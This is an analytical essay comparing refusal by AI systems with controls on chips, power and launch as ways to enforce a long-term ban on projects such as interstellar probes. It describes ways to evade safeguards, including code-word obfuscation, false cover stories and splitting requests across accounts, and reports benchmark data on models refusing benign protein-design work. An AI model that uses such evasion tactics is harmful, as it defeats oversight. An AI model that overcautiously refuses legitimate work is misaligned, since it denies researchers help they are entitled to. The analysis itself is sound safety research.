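# Selective Refusal by AI Systems versus Blanket Control of Compute, Energy and Launch

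## What is being compared: refusal by AI systems and control of physical inputs

A society that wants to prevent some kind of project can restrict either the help the project gets from AI systems or the physical inputs it needs. If engineers do most of their design work with AI systems, those systems can decline to work on the forbidden project and still assist with everything else. *AI-judged restraint* means that an AI system decides whether to help, request by request or project by project. The society can instead limit a physical input that the project cannot do without, such as advanced chips, electrical power or a place on a rocket. A *physical chokepoint* is a scarce physical input with few suppliers, so whoever controls it limits everything that depends on it.

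AI companies already train their models to refuse help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and governments already restrict exports of advanced chips and license rocket launches. The question of whether either kind of restraint could last for centuries is more unusual, and it comes from one area of moral philosophy.

### The long reflection

The *long reflection* is a proposed period in which humanity, having made itself reasonably safe from extinction and permanent collapse, puts off irreversible steps while it works out what it values. Its best-known advocates are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* says that locking in values and "spreading across the stars" should both wait. The economist Robin Hanson quotes this passage in his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, and objects that a central power able to enforce such a pause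 might end up freezing values itself. Proposed lengths vary widely. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that the period could last for centuries, and the EA Forum entry *Long reflection* lists figures from centuries up to millions of years. The blog essay *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI might eventually do more reflecting in a few years than humans could in a thousand. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, reprints an interview in which MacAskill imagines a civilization far more powerful than ours that spends tens of thousands of years not moving to the stars. Because such a civilization would be able to go, it would need some form of restraint.

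Ord expects that many people would pursue other projects during the long reflection. *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought in which MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal, counts material abundance and scientific knowledge among the things a society would want whatever it later decided to aim for. So the restraint should apply only to a short list of projects and leave laboratories, hospitals and factories alone. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), also from Forethought, gives two examples of how a society might gain time: international caps on computation, and a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there. A cap on computation limits an input whatever people want it for, but enforcing a ban on settlement requires someone to recognize when a project has the prohibited purpose.

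*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) estimates that each year of delay reduces humanity's potential by about one part in five billion, because distant galaxies drift out of reach. Ten thousand years of delay would then reduce it by two parts in a million, so waiting by itself seems to do little harm. But the estimate leaves out what people living through that time would lose if the method of waiting also took away their telescopes, medicines or economic growth. The choice between AI-judged restraint and physical chokepoints depends largely on that loss.

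### How AI systems hold back help

No company trains its models to refuse help with starships. A long restraint would presumably build on existing safeguards, which for now target misuse in biology and computer security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes how the company prepared a model with unusually strong hacking abilities for release, lists three layers: refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, and offline detection that lets the company act against people who misuse the model.

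Trained refusal is the innermost layer. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further to refuse certain requests, fully or partly. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains that for *dual-use* requests, those useful for both beneficial and harmful ends, the company trains its models to give general explanations but withhold step-by-step laboratory instructions. Such an answer can still inform an expert without giving a novice a recipe to follow.

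The weakness of trained refusal is that people can get around it with a *jailbreak*, a prompt worded to get a model past its training. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves roughly one hostile request in twelve for the other layers to catch. The figure covers only hostile requests, so it doesn't measure how much honest security work Astra refuses.

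A *safety classifier* is a smaller AI system that screens a user's requests to a model and the model's answers. Because it is separate from the model, it can still block a user who has got past the model's own refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a pair of classifiers, one that checks the user's input and one that checks the model's output as it appears. The researchers trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and prohibited content, so that they could change the list and retrain when a new threat emerged. The output classifier stops many common jailbreaks, and the input classifier screens for attempts to get around the output classifier.

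Users can still disguise harmful requests. If a user first gets the model to agree that "flour" stands for some dangerous ingredient, the answer on its own reads like a baking recipe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) addresses such obfuscation with classifiers that judge each answer together with the preceding conversation. It also arranges classifiers in a cascade, in which a small classifier checks all traffic and one that needs more compute examines only what the first has flagged. This saves compute, which matters because a screen that needs too much of it will not be run on every request.

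Review of whole accounts is the outermost layer, and the only one that can catch a project split into innocent-looking pieces. Under the biology safeguards that OpenAI describes, a suspicious exchange leads to a blocked answer, then automated review and, where necessary, human review. The company may suspend the account and, in egregious cases, notify the police. Account review also lets a company treat users differently. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and its biology plans include fuller access for vetted institutions. *Verified access* is the general term for applying looser safeguards to users after checking their identity and purpose.

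These safeguards need constant upkeep. *Risky Business*, an outside summary of the biology safeguards by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also describes a rapid-response effort that monitors social media for newly discovered vulnerabilities and patches them. Such an effort seems unlikely to last ten thousand years. *AGI and lock-in* describes a more durable arrangement for much more advanced systems. A society could preserve AI minds, using digital error correction to keep them unchanged over millions of years, and have them judge new cases under a standing rule such as a weapons ban. This would keep their judgment from drifting, but it would also preserve their blind spots, and people might still be able to deceive them.

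### What makes an input a chokepoint

Controlling a physical input does not require knowing what the user intends. The controller only has to count units and limit the total. This control can stop a given project only if the project needs a large amount of the input, substitutes are poor, and there are few enough suppliers to supervise them all.

Advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, and those factories depend on lithography machines that a single Dutch company makes. Electricity has many producers, but a large data center can draw as much power as a city, so it needs a grid connection or its own power station, and both are slow to obtain and hard to hide. Only a few states and companies have rockets that can send a heavy craft beyond Earth's orbit, and nobody can launch one in secret.

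Electricity fits the definition least well, since a determined group can buy turbines or solar panels. None of the three can be controlled completely. People smuggle and stockpile chips, and a state that cannot buy rockets may learn to build them. OpenAI similarly concedes that access to laboratories and sensitive materials is a barrier in biology, but not an absolute one. Physical controls are harder to defeat by argument, though, since a clever cover story may get a model to explain a rocket engine but will not produce a rocket.

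### A probe and a telescope

Suppose a civilization has banned settling other star systems during its long reflection, and a group wants to do it anyway with a robotic probe. Ord divides such a voyage into acceleration, survival on the way, deceleration and building a base at the far end. Meanwhile, astronomers are planning a large space telescope. Both groups want the same heavy rocket, a lot of computing time for simulations, and engineering help with light structures, precise pointing and electronics that run for decades without repair. Unlike the telescope, the probe also has to stop at another star and build something there.

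(The word "forbidden" hides a difficulty. Critics whom the EA Forum entry cites argue that a civilization could hardly make itself safe in the first place without irreversible decisions, some of them about space colonization. The edges of the list would be in dispute. The probe is as clear a case as one could ask for.)

AI systems that decide whom to help can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a legitimate project that the restraint stops, as when the AI mistakes a telescope for a probe and refuses to work on it. A *miss* is a forbidden project that gets through, as when the AI mistakes a probe for a telescope and helps to design it. The *base rate* is the share of all projects that are forbidden. It is probably tiny, since most people who want a heavy rocket do not want it for colonization.

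Suppose a thousand projects apply for heavy rockets over some decades and one of them is a probe, a base rate of one in a thousand. The AI systems stop the probe and also, by mistake, 20 of the 999 legitimate projects. *Precision* is the share of what a restraint stops that it was meant to stop, which here is 1 out of 21, or just under 5%. Precision is low even though the systems wrongly refused only 2% of legitimate projects, because the base rate is low. With ten probes among the thousand and the same error rates, precision would be about a third. A ban on heavy launches would stop all one thousand projects to prevent one, so its precision would be 0.1%.

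Suppose the probe's builders try to get around both restraints. They pose as telescope engineers to ask about long-lived electronics, as planetary scientists to ask about braking, and as a mining firm to ask about self-assembling factories. A model that sees one question at a time has little reason to refuse. A classifier that reads whole conversations is more likely to catch them, and account review more likely still, unless they spread the work over many accounts. If the builders succeed, the AI systems have stopped 20 legitimate projects and no probe, so their precision is zero. The launch ban works as well as before, because it never depended on what anyone said. *Robustness* is how well a restraint keeps working when capable people try to get around it, and on these assumptions the launch ban is much more robust than refusal by AI systems.

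*Collateral cost* is the value of the legitimate activity lost to a restraint. Under AI-judged restraint, the astronomers may lose months to an appeal, or lose the telescope if nobody hears the appeal. Under the launch ban, they certainly lose the telescope, and every other user of heavy rockets loses their launches too. Counting the stopped projects gives only a rough measure of this loss, since one telescope may be worth more to science than a dozen routine satellites.

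The two errors also differ greatly in severity. Astronomers can launch a delayed telescope later, but nobody can recall a probe that has left the solar system. Companies already reason this way about biological weapons. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reports Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI as saying that neither 99% nor "one in 100,000 performance" would be good enough. He said the company needed something near perfection, with human monitors catching what the automated systems missed before it could do harm. A developer who wants misses that rare will usually accept more false positives. OpenAI warns Astra's users that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, and expects more friction at release than it ultimately intends. The probe is easier to monitor in one respect, because its builders need years between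 the first design question and liftoff, which leaves time to discover a mistake.

### Two questions, and the evidence for each

Restraint might not have to give up precision to gain robustness. The example of the probe and the telescope suggests that it does, because people can lie about their purposes to a system that considers them, while a quota on rockets applies regardless of purpose. But the numbers in that example are assumed. AI systems with enough context might detect most disguised requests, and a physical control might attach to a component that a probe needs and a telescope does not. The theory of error rates and of legal rules predicts how hard the trade-off should be. Controlled tests measure how well AI models distinguish forbidden requests from legitimate ones that resemble them. Deployed safeguards add evidence from real attackers and customers, though the companies themselves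 report most of it. For physical controls, the relevant evidence comes from engineering design studies of whether controls on chips, power or launch can discriminate between uses.

History is more useful than testing for judging how blanket controls harm people who were never their target. Governments have restricted physical goods for security reasons for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects on science, satellites and medicine. Newer limits on chips and electricity show who else is affected when the restricted input is computing. These records cover decades at most, and a long reflection might last for centuries. Estimates of the harm over the full period therefore have to come from economic models, and they depend heavily on the models' assumptions about growth.

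## Theory: what error rates and legal rules predict

How much precision a society should give up for robustness depends on how often each kind of restraint errs and on what the errors cost. Signal detection theory, which deals with decisions on uncertain evidence, combines these quantities in one sum. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give its general form: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. If correct decisions count as zero and only mistakes cost anything, the sum for a restraint on projects is

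expected loss per project = p·m·H + (1 − p)·f·C

The base rate is p. The miss rate m is the share of forbidden projects that get through, and H is the harm one of them does. The false-positive rate f is the share of legitimate projects the restraint stops, and C is the loss from stopping one.

### When a blanket control costs less than a judge

Each kind of restraint has its own m and f. Writing the sum once for each and rearranging shows that a chokepoint does less damage than AI-judged restraint when

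H/C > (1 − p)·(f_choke − f_AI) / [p·(m_AI − m_choke)]

The fraction divides the number of extra legitimate projects that the chokepoint stops by the number of extra forbidden ones it stops. The result is how many legitimate projects the society gives up to prevent one more forbidden project.

Suppose, using invented rates, that one project in 100,000 is forbidden. A chokepoint stops every legitimate project, so its f is 1, and it lets through 1% of forbidden projects because some people smuggle or stockpile what they need. AI systems wrongly stop one legitimate project in 1,000 and miss 5% of the forbidden ones. Out of a million projects, ten are forbidden, and on average the AI systems let 0.5 of them through while the chokepoint lets through 0.1. The AI systems stop about 1,000 legitimate projects, and the chokepoint stops all 999,990. The chokepoint therefore stops 0.4 more forbidden projects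 and about 999,000 more legitimate ones, or roughly 2.5 million legitimate projects for each extra forbidden one. If an average legitimate project is worth $100 million, the chokepoint would cost less overall only if each forbidden project that got through did more than about $250 trillion of harm, which is about two years of the world's present economic output.

Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the rest.

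| Input changed | Break-even H/C |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 million |
| Base rate of 1 in 1,000 | 25,000 |
| Base rate of 1 in 1 million | 25 million |
| AI systems miss 50% of forbidden projects | 200,000 |
| AI systems miss 2% of forbidden projects | 10 million |
| AI systems wrongly stop 10% of legitimate projects | 2.25 million |
| Chokepoint misses 4% of forbidden projects | 10 million |
| Chokepoint stops only 10% of legitimate projects | 250,000 |

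A hundredfold rise in the AI systems' false positives lowers the break-even level of harm by only a tenth, because a control that stops everything still blocks ten times as many legitimate projects. The chokepoint's own false positives matter far more. If engineers could make the chokepoint let nine in ten legitimate projects through, it would be worth using at a tenth of the harm. If it misses as many forbidden projects as the AI systems do, it is not worth using at any level of harm.

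With no restraint, all projects go ahead, whether forbidden or legitimate. Compared with that, the chokepoint is worthwhile once H/C passes about 101,000, and AI-judged restraint is worthwhile once H/C passes about 105. A society that compared a launch ban only with no restraint would therefore adopt the ban at an H/C about 25 times too low.

The formula also uses the same C for every stopped project, which probably favors the chokepoint. Losing one weather satellite in a thousand does little damage because the others fill in, but a ban that removes all of them leaves forecasters with no satellite data. If the average loss is ten times larger when everything stops together, the break-even rises to about 25 million. But someone who believes that one escaped probe would forfeit most of humanity's future will put H above any of these figures, and will choose between the two approaches almost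 entirely by their miss rates.

### Why most flags are wrong when targets are rare

At a base rate of one in 100,000, precision is even lower than among the thousand rocket projects. Out of a million projects, the AI systems in the example stop an average of 9.5 forbidden ones and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so their precision is just under 1%.

In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) derives how accurate a tool must be for its flags to be reliable, using the tools that American courts use to predict which defendants will commit violence before trial. The likelihood ratio is the share of true cases that a tool flags divided by the share of other cases that it flags. For at least half of the flags to be right, this ratio must be at least (1 − p)/p, where p is the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, the ratio must be at least 99, and Pollanen puts existing court tools at about 2 to 6.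 At a base rate of one in 100,000, it must be at least 99,999, whereas the AI systems in the example reach 950. The bound applies to both neural networks and human judges. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it doesn't change how the cases are ranked.

Security agencies face the same problem when they screen their own staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 20 of them serious security violators, who take a lie-detector test more accurate than any in real use. If the test catches 16 of the 20, it also marks about 1,600 loyal employees as deceptive. The base rate matters more here than the quality of the test. In a criminal case where half the suspects are guilty, about 81% of those who fail a weaker test, set to catch half the liars, would be lying. If one examinee in a thousand were lying, that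 share would fall to about 0.4%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, similarly concluded that false alarms limit intrusion-detection software more than missed break-ins do. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how closely the harmless cases resemble attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), with attacks making up 2% of cases, about 12% of a detector's alarms were correct when the harmless activity was ordinary, but only 4% when it was hard to tell from an attack. A false-positive rate averaged over all rocket users may therefore greatly understate the rate for telescopes.

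AI-judged restraint can be worthwhile even when its precision is low. The systems in the example stop about 105 legitimate projects for each forbidden one, which is worthwhile if a miss does more than 105 times the harm of a wrongful stop. Low precision is still a reason to examine flagged projects more closely before stopping them. If a second reviewer had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, stopping only the projects both flagged would raise precision from 1% to about 90%, but it would also raise the miss rate from 5% to nearly 10%. Independence is doubtful, though, because a cover story that deceives one reviewer may well deceive another.

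Taking time before acting helps more. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring all alarms, which makes the detector useless. Waiting is risky when an intruder can finish in minutes, but a society that suspected a starship project could let design work continue for years while it gathered evidence, and save its refusal for a later stage.

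### How disguise changes the sum

So far m and f have been fixed, but whoever runs an AI judge can lower one by raising the other. Suppose the judge gives every project a suspicion score and stops all projects above a threshold. Suppose also that the scores of legitimate and forbidden projects form two bell curves of equal width, with the forbidden projects' curve further up the scale. The *separation* is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, the usual measure of a bell curve's width. Where the curves overlap, some mistakes are unavoidable. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden projects but also stops more legitimate ones. The National Research Council uses the same model and points out that, at a given accuracy, moving the threshold is the only way to reduce either error.

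Suppose the society insists on catching 99% of forbidden projects. With a separation of 3, the threshold needed to do this also stops 25% of legitimate projects. If the probe's builders then learn to sound like astronomers, their curve moves one unit closer to the legitimate one. At the same threshold, misses rise from 1% to about 9%. To catch 99% again, the society must lower the threshold until it stops 63% of legitimate projects.

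A better judge has a separation of 5 and catches 99% while stopping only 0.4% of legitimate projects. When disguise cuts its separation to 4, its misses also rise to about 9% if the threshold stays put, but restoring the 99% means stopping just 4.7% of legitimate projects. So robustness costs precision for any given judge, and a better judge reduces the price. (The hypothetical lie detector, which is better than real ones, has a separation of about 1.8.)

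This changes how to interpret the break-even of 2.5 million. On the two-curve model, the AI systems in that example have a separation of about 4.7. With a lower threshold, they could match the chokepoint's 1% miss rate while stopping 0.8% of legitimate projects, whereas the chokepoint stops all of them. If disguise reduced the separation by one unit, they would have to stop about 8% to keep the same miss rate. A society that trusts the two-curve model should therefore lower the AI systems' threshold before it restricts the input. The additional projects that a lower threshold stops, most of them harmless, form a *safety margin*, and AI companies already accept one in some fields.

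To minimize expected loss, the judge should stop every project whose chance of being forbidden exceeds C/(H + C), where H is the loss from allowing a forbidden project and C is the loss from stopping a permitted one. When H is 2.5 million times C, this threshold is about one in 2.5 million. The average project has a one in 100,000 chance of being forbidden, so a project can go ahead only if it looks at least 25 times less likely than average to be forbidden. At stakes this high, the burden of proof falls on applicants even with no chokepoint in place.

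Nobody knows H, and a compromise between estimates can set the wrong threshold. Lynn and colleagues show that the best threshold for an average cost is not the average of the best thresholds for each possible cost. Suppose one adviser thinks H/C is 10,000, another thinks it is 100 million, and the society finds them equally credible. On the bell-curve model, splitting the difference between their preferred thresholds amounts to assuming a ratio of one million. Minimizing the expected loss means averaging the harms instead, which gives a ratio of about 50 million and calls for a much more suspicious judge.

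Bell curves overstate the judge's accuracy because they assume that disguise shifts every forbidden project's score by the same modest amount. Suppose 2% of forbidden projects have a cover so good that the judge scores them exactly as it scores legitimate ones. To hold total misses to 1%, the judge must stop at least half of these, which means also stopping half of all legitimate projects. If 5% of forbidden projects have perfect cover, it must stop at least 80% of both. The case for a chokepoint is then strong, because if skilled builders can make a probe project look exactly like a telescope project, any judge that reliably stops probe projects will be nearly as indiscriminate as a launch ban.

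### Misses over a thousand years

A restraint that works well in any one year can still fail over a long reflection. If it has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, independently of other years, its chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Over ten thousand years, the chance falls to about one in 22,000. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, it would need a yearly risk of failure of about one in 95,000.

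A 1% miss rate produces that 0.1% yearly risk if somebody attempts a forbidden project once a decade, or a hundred times in a thousand years. The chokepoint in the example would have a 37% chance of stopping all hundred attempts, and the AI systems, with their 5% miss rate, would have a 0.6% chance. The chokepoint's advantage is smaller when attempts are very rare or very common. With a single attempt, the chances are 99% and 95%. With a thousand attempts, or one a year, both are close to zero, so the chokepoint only postpones the failure.

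Because nobody can recall a departed probe, the first miss may cause most of the harm. The break-even formula counts the full H for each miss, so it overstates the harm of later ones when several are likely. The assumption of a constant yearly risk may also be too pessimistic. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the chance that the restraint never fails stays above 80%. The risk would fall like this only if people found and closed weaknesses faster than builders discovered new ones. The loss from stopped projects accumulates over the same centuries, and it compounds if it slows economic growth.

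### Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

With a better judge, less has to be given up for robustness, so it matters whether engineers can build one that is both accurate and hard to deceive. Machine-learning researchers have argued about a version of this question since 2018, mostly using image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, such as a photograph of a dog with a few pixels changed. In *adversarial training*, the usual defense, the developer searches for the small alteration to each training example that most misleads the classifier, then trains the classifier on the altered version.

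*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that accuracy and robustness to attack conflict in a simple artificial task with two classes. One feature points to the right class 95% of the time. Many others are only weakly informative, but their average is right more than 99% of the time, so a classifier must rely on them to exceed 95% accuracy. An attacker who can shift every feature by a small amount can reverse all the weak ones. Any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on unaltered examples therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% in both conditions. More data would not help, because the conflict lies in the task itself.

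A screen for starships could easily have the same structure. Phrasing, choice of software and the order of questions might together identify most probe builders, and the builders could change all three with little effort. The need to brake at another star is harder to hide, but a judge that relied on it alone might be less accurate about people who were not trying to hide anything.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, answered that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in real image recognition. They measured how far apart pictures of different classes are in four standard collections. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while attackers in the usual tests may alter an image by only 0.031. If every dog picture is more than twice as far from every cat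 picture as an attacker can move it, a classifier that picks the nearer class is always right, even under attack. Tsipras and colleagues' proof, by contrast, depends on classes that overlap and on an attack large enough to bridge the distance between their averages.

That shows what is possible in principle, at least for those collections, but in practice Yang and colleagues still found a large gap between accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 93.8% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack. The most robust method they compared classified 84.5% of unaltered images correctly and 48.6% under attack. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised its accuracy under attack to 52.3% without lowering its accuracy on unaltered images. They attributed the gap to existing training methods,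 which produced networks that did much better on their training images than on new ones.

Whether robustness must reduce accuracy is unsettled. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the conflict as a theorem about only some distributions of data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves, for one simplified type of model, that adversarial training doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy in some settings but reduces it by a fixed amount in others, even with unlimited data. Researchers also disagree about the cause. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) recounts a proposal by Nakkiran that accuracy suffers because the models are too simple for the task. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) blames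 shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere, and recommends using features that cause the outcome. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) acknowledges that greater robustness still often means lower accuracy on harmless inputs.

The useful part of the dispute for AI-judged restraint is Yang and colleagues' condition that the classes be further apart than an attacker can move them. When an astronomer and a probe builder ask the same question word for word, the distance between their requests is zero, and no training method can tell them apart. Their complete designs are further apart, so an AI system that sees the designs might be both accurate and robust. But a probe builder can rewrite an entire application, whereas an attacker in the image tests is allowed to change each pixel only slightly. Yang and colleagues warned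 that identifying criminal activity requires a much broader kind of robustness than anyone had studied.

### Rules, standards and machines that apply them

Legal scholars have long debated how finely a law should distinguish between cases. A ban on any craft above 20 tonnes leaving Earth's orbit is a *rule*, and a ban on any craft leaving to settle another star system is a *standard*. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, and a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. The 20-tonne limit would stop a heavy telescope, which is a false positive, and allow a 19-tonne settlement probe, which is a miss.

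*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how detailed a law is and when its details are set as separate choices. A launch ban is blunt because it is simple, but a rule can be very detailed. For example, it might permit a heavy craft to leave if the craft carries no engine capable of braking at another star and no machinery that can build copies of itself.

A detailed rule costs more to write, however, because the regulator has to find out in advance what each kind of project should be allowed to do. Under a standard, each applicant and then the court do that work. A regulator with limited knowledge will tend to write a short rule and accept the errors.

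Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect AI to remove this difficulty. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into simple commands, called micro-directives, for every situation. Casey and Niblett claim that these would have the benefits of both rules and standards without the drawbacks of either. A team planning a space telescope could submit its design and learn at once whether it may launch. If that worked, a prohibition could be as clear as a launch ban and still let the telescope fly.

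One reply is that advances in computing favor standards over rules but don't end the need to choose between them. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that the main drawback of standards is uncertainty about how a court will apply them, and that this drawback shrinks as software gets better at finding and predicting the law. Standards also let the law adapt to new facts. A prohibition meant to last for centuries needs some of that flexibility, since its drafters cannot foresee every kind of spacecraft. But later interpreters could use the same flexibility to weaken the prohibition.

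Inconsistency is another old complaint about standards. *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules* (Bernstein, 2025) criticizes the American Supreme Court for relying on standards, because they give lower courts wide discretion and so lead to inconsistent results. A single AI model that decides every case could be far more consistent than thousands of judges. But if all its copies share a weakness, a cover story that deceives one copy will deceive the rest, whereas a builder who deceives one human judge still has to deceive the next.

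Clear rules can help people who want to break the law. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, consider a state that lacks the resources to enforce every law. When it leaves a rule unenforced, people can tell fairly clearly what they can get away with. They are less sure when a standard goes unenforced, so they may comply even though the state could not have made them. Micro-directives would lose that advantage, because builders could submit one design after another and use the approvals to find the limit of what is permitted. The operator could limit attempts or give vaguer reasons for refusal, but honest applicants would then learn less about what they may do.

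The most important objection for restraint is that a machine depends on what applicants say about their purposes. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) drops the usual assumption that everyone knows what it costs people to obey. When those costs are private, a standard leaves people room to act strategically, and a rule does not. Purposes are also private. A machine can work out in an instant what the law requires of a telescope, but it relies on the applicant's claim that the craft is a telescope. Micro-directives therefore make precision easy to achieve, but not robust to false claims. To make it robust, the commands would have to depend on things an inspector can check, such as engines, fuel and machinery. They could then distinguish a probe from a telescope only as long as the probe needed parts that the telescope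 did not.

### The missing error rates

Neither the formulas nor the legal arguments supply values for m, f or the separation that remains after disguise. The National Research Council notes that nobody knows the true base rate in a screening program either, because the people who pass include an unknown number of the guilty. For the same reason, a record with no known incidents is weak evidence of a low miss rate. The restraint may have stopped everyone who tried, nobody may have tried, or someone may have succeeded and not yet been discovered.

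To be 95% confident that a restraint misses fewer than one forbidden project in a thousand, an evaluator needs to see about 3,000 attempts without a miss. If one project in 100,000 is forbidden, ordinary traffic would contain that many attempts only after about 300 million projects, which would take far too long. Evaluators therefore have to stage the attempts themselves, and the miss rate they measure will hold only for builders no more skilled than the testers who posed as them.

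## Controlled tests: how well AI models separate forbidden from legitimate work

Staged requests can supply some of the missing error rates because the evaluator knows in advance which ones a model should refuse. The hard part is choosing the legitimate requests. A model can easily tell a request for help with a weather satellite from one for help with a starship. The probe and the telescope need nearly the same help, so a test shows whether a model can tell them apart only if its legitimate requests closely resemble its forbidden ones.

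Early tests measured *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest (2024) used 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. OR-Bench's best-known result, cited in *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), is a correlation of 0.89 between safety scores and over-refusal rates across 32 models. Models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too, as one would expect if they were equally good at telling the two apart but had different thresholds for refusing. Newer models have replaced most of those 32, and newer tests use legitimate requests that are much harder to tell from forbidden ones.

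### Matched requests in protein design

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested models on requests for help with computational protein design. They wrote 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. All three prompts in a set ask for the same kind of work, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, and only the risk class of the target is meant to change. In the benign version the target is a human protein with no biosecurity flag. The borderline version names a protein from a pathogen that calls for a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. The "dual-use" version names a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. (The match is close but imperfect. In the set that the paper prints as a sample, the wording and the named software also differ a little.)

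In May 2026 they gave every prompt to 19 models, five times each, and had other AI models classify the answers. The strict refusal rate, which counts outright refusals and answers that deflect to another task, ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The abstract and the table of models both give these figures, but one passage of the results section gives 0.6% and 94.9%.

A model that refused everything would have the highest refusal rate and no judgment at all. Weidener and colleagues therefore also report *Youden's J*, a measure that comes from medical diagnosis:

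J = refusal rate on dual-use prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

A J of 1 means the model refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign one, and a J of 0 means it refuses both equally often. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of dual-use prompts and 3.0% of benign ones, so its J is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787. That is the highest in the group, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every dual-use prompt and 76.6% of benign ones, so its J is 1.000 − 0.766 = 0.234. Kimi K2.6, which refused most often overall, has a J of 0.038.

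On the two-curve model, Grok's rates correspond to a separation of about 2.8, well below the 4.7 of the AI systems in the invented example. With a separation of 2.8, Grok would have to refuse about 32% of the benign prompts to catch 99% of the dual-use ones. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same rates, refusing every dual-use prompt and about a third of the benign ones. They may distinguish the two kinds of prompt about as well as Grok does, but with a lower threshold for refusal.

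Opus 4.7's J is 65% lower than Opus 4.5's because refusals of benign prompts more than doubled, while refusals of dual-use prompts were already at 100%. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration, not a safety improvement. Their data clearly show that the change hinders biologists. But a wider safety margin would be meant to catch disguised requests, and the benchmark contains none, so the benefit of the change remains unmeasured.

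### Refusing a topic and judging a purpose

The dual-use prompts are imperfect stand-ins for forbidden work because they describe legitimate research. A protein that binds a bacterial toxin, for example, could be the start of an antidote. A model can therefore raise its J, as defined here, by avoiding a topic. A crude filter that blocked every named toxin and pathogen would score 1, while a perfect judge of purpose would presumably help with most or all of the 141 prompts and score near 0.

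Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that any model should refuse. Each is a request for practical help toward an explicitly harmful aim, with no medical or defensive framing. Replacing the dual-use refusal rate with the refusal rate on these prompts gives a second version of J, which comes closer to measuring whether a model responds to the purpose of a request.

| Model | Benign | Dual-use | Openly harmful | J, dual-use | J, openly harmful |
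|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

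Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score goes from poor to one of the best. The model refused nearly all the openly harmful prompts and helped, at least in part, with most of the dual-use ones. It answered 64% of the dual-use prompts only partially, with caveats or omissions. Nobody has checked whether those partial answers would help an attacker, so it is unclear whether the model showed good judgment.

The 15 prompts are also too few and too blunt to establish a low miss rate. A model that refused all 15 could still miss up to about 18% of similar prompts, at 95% confidence. The prompts state their harmful aims openly, which a capable attacker would not do.

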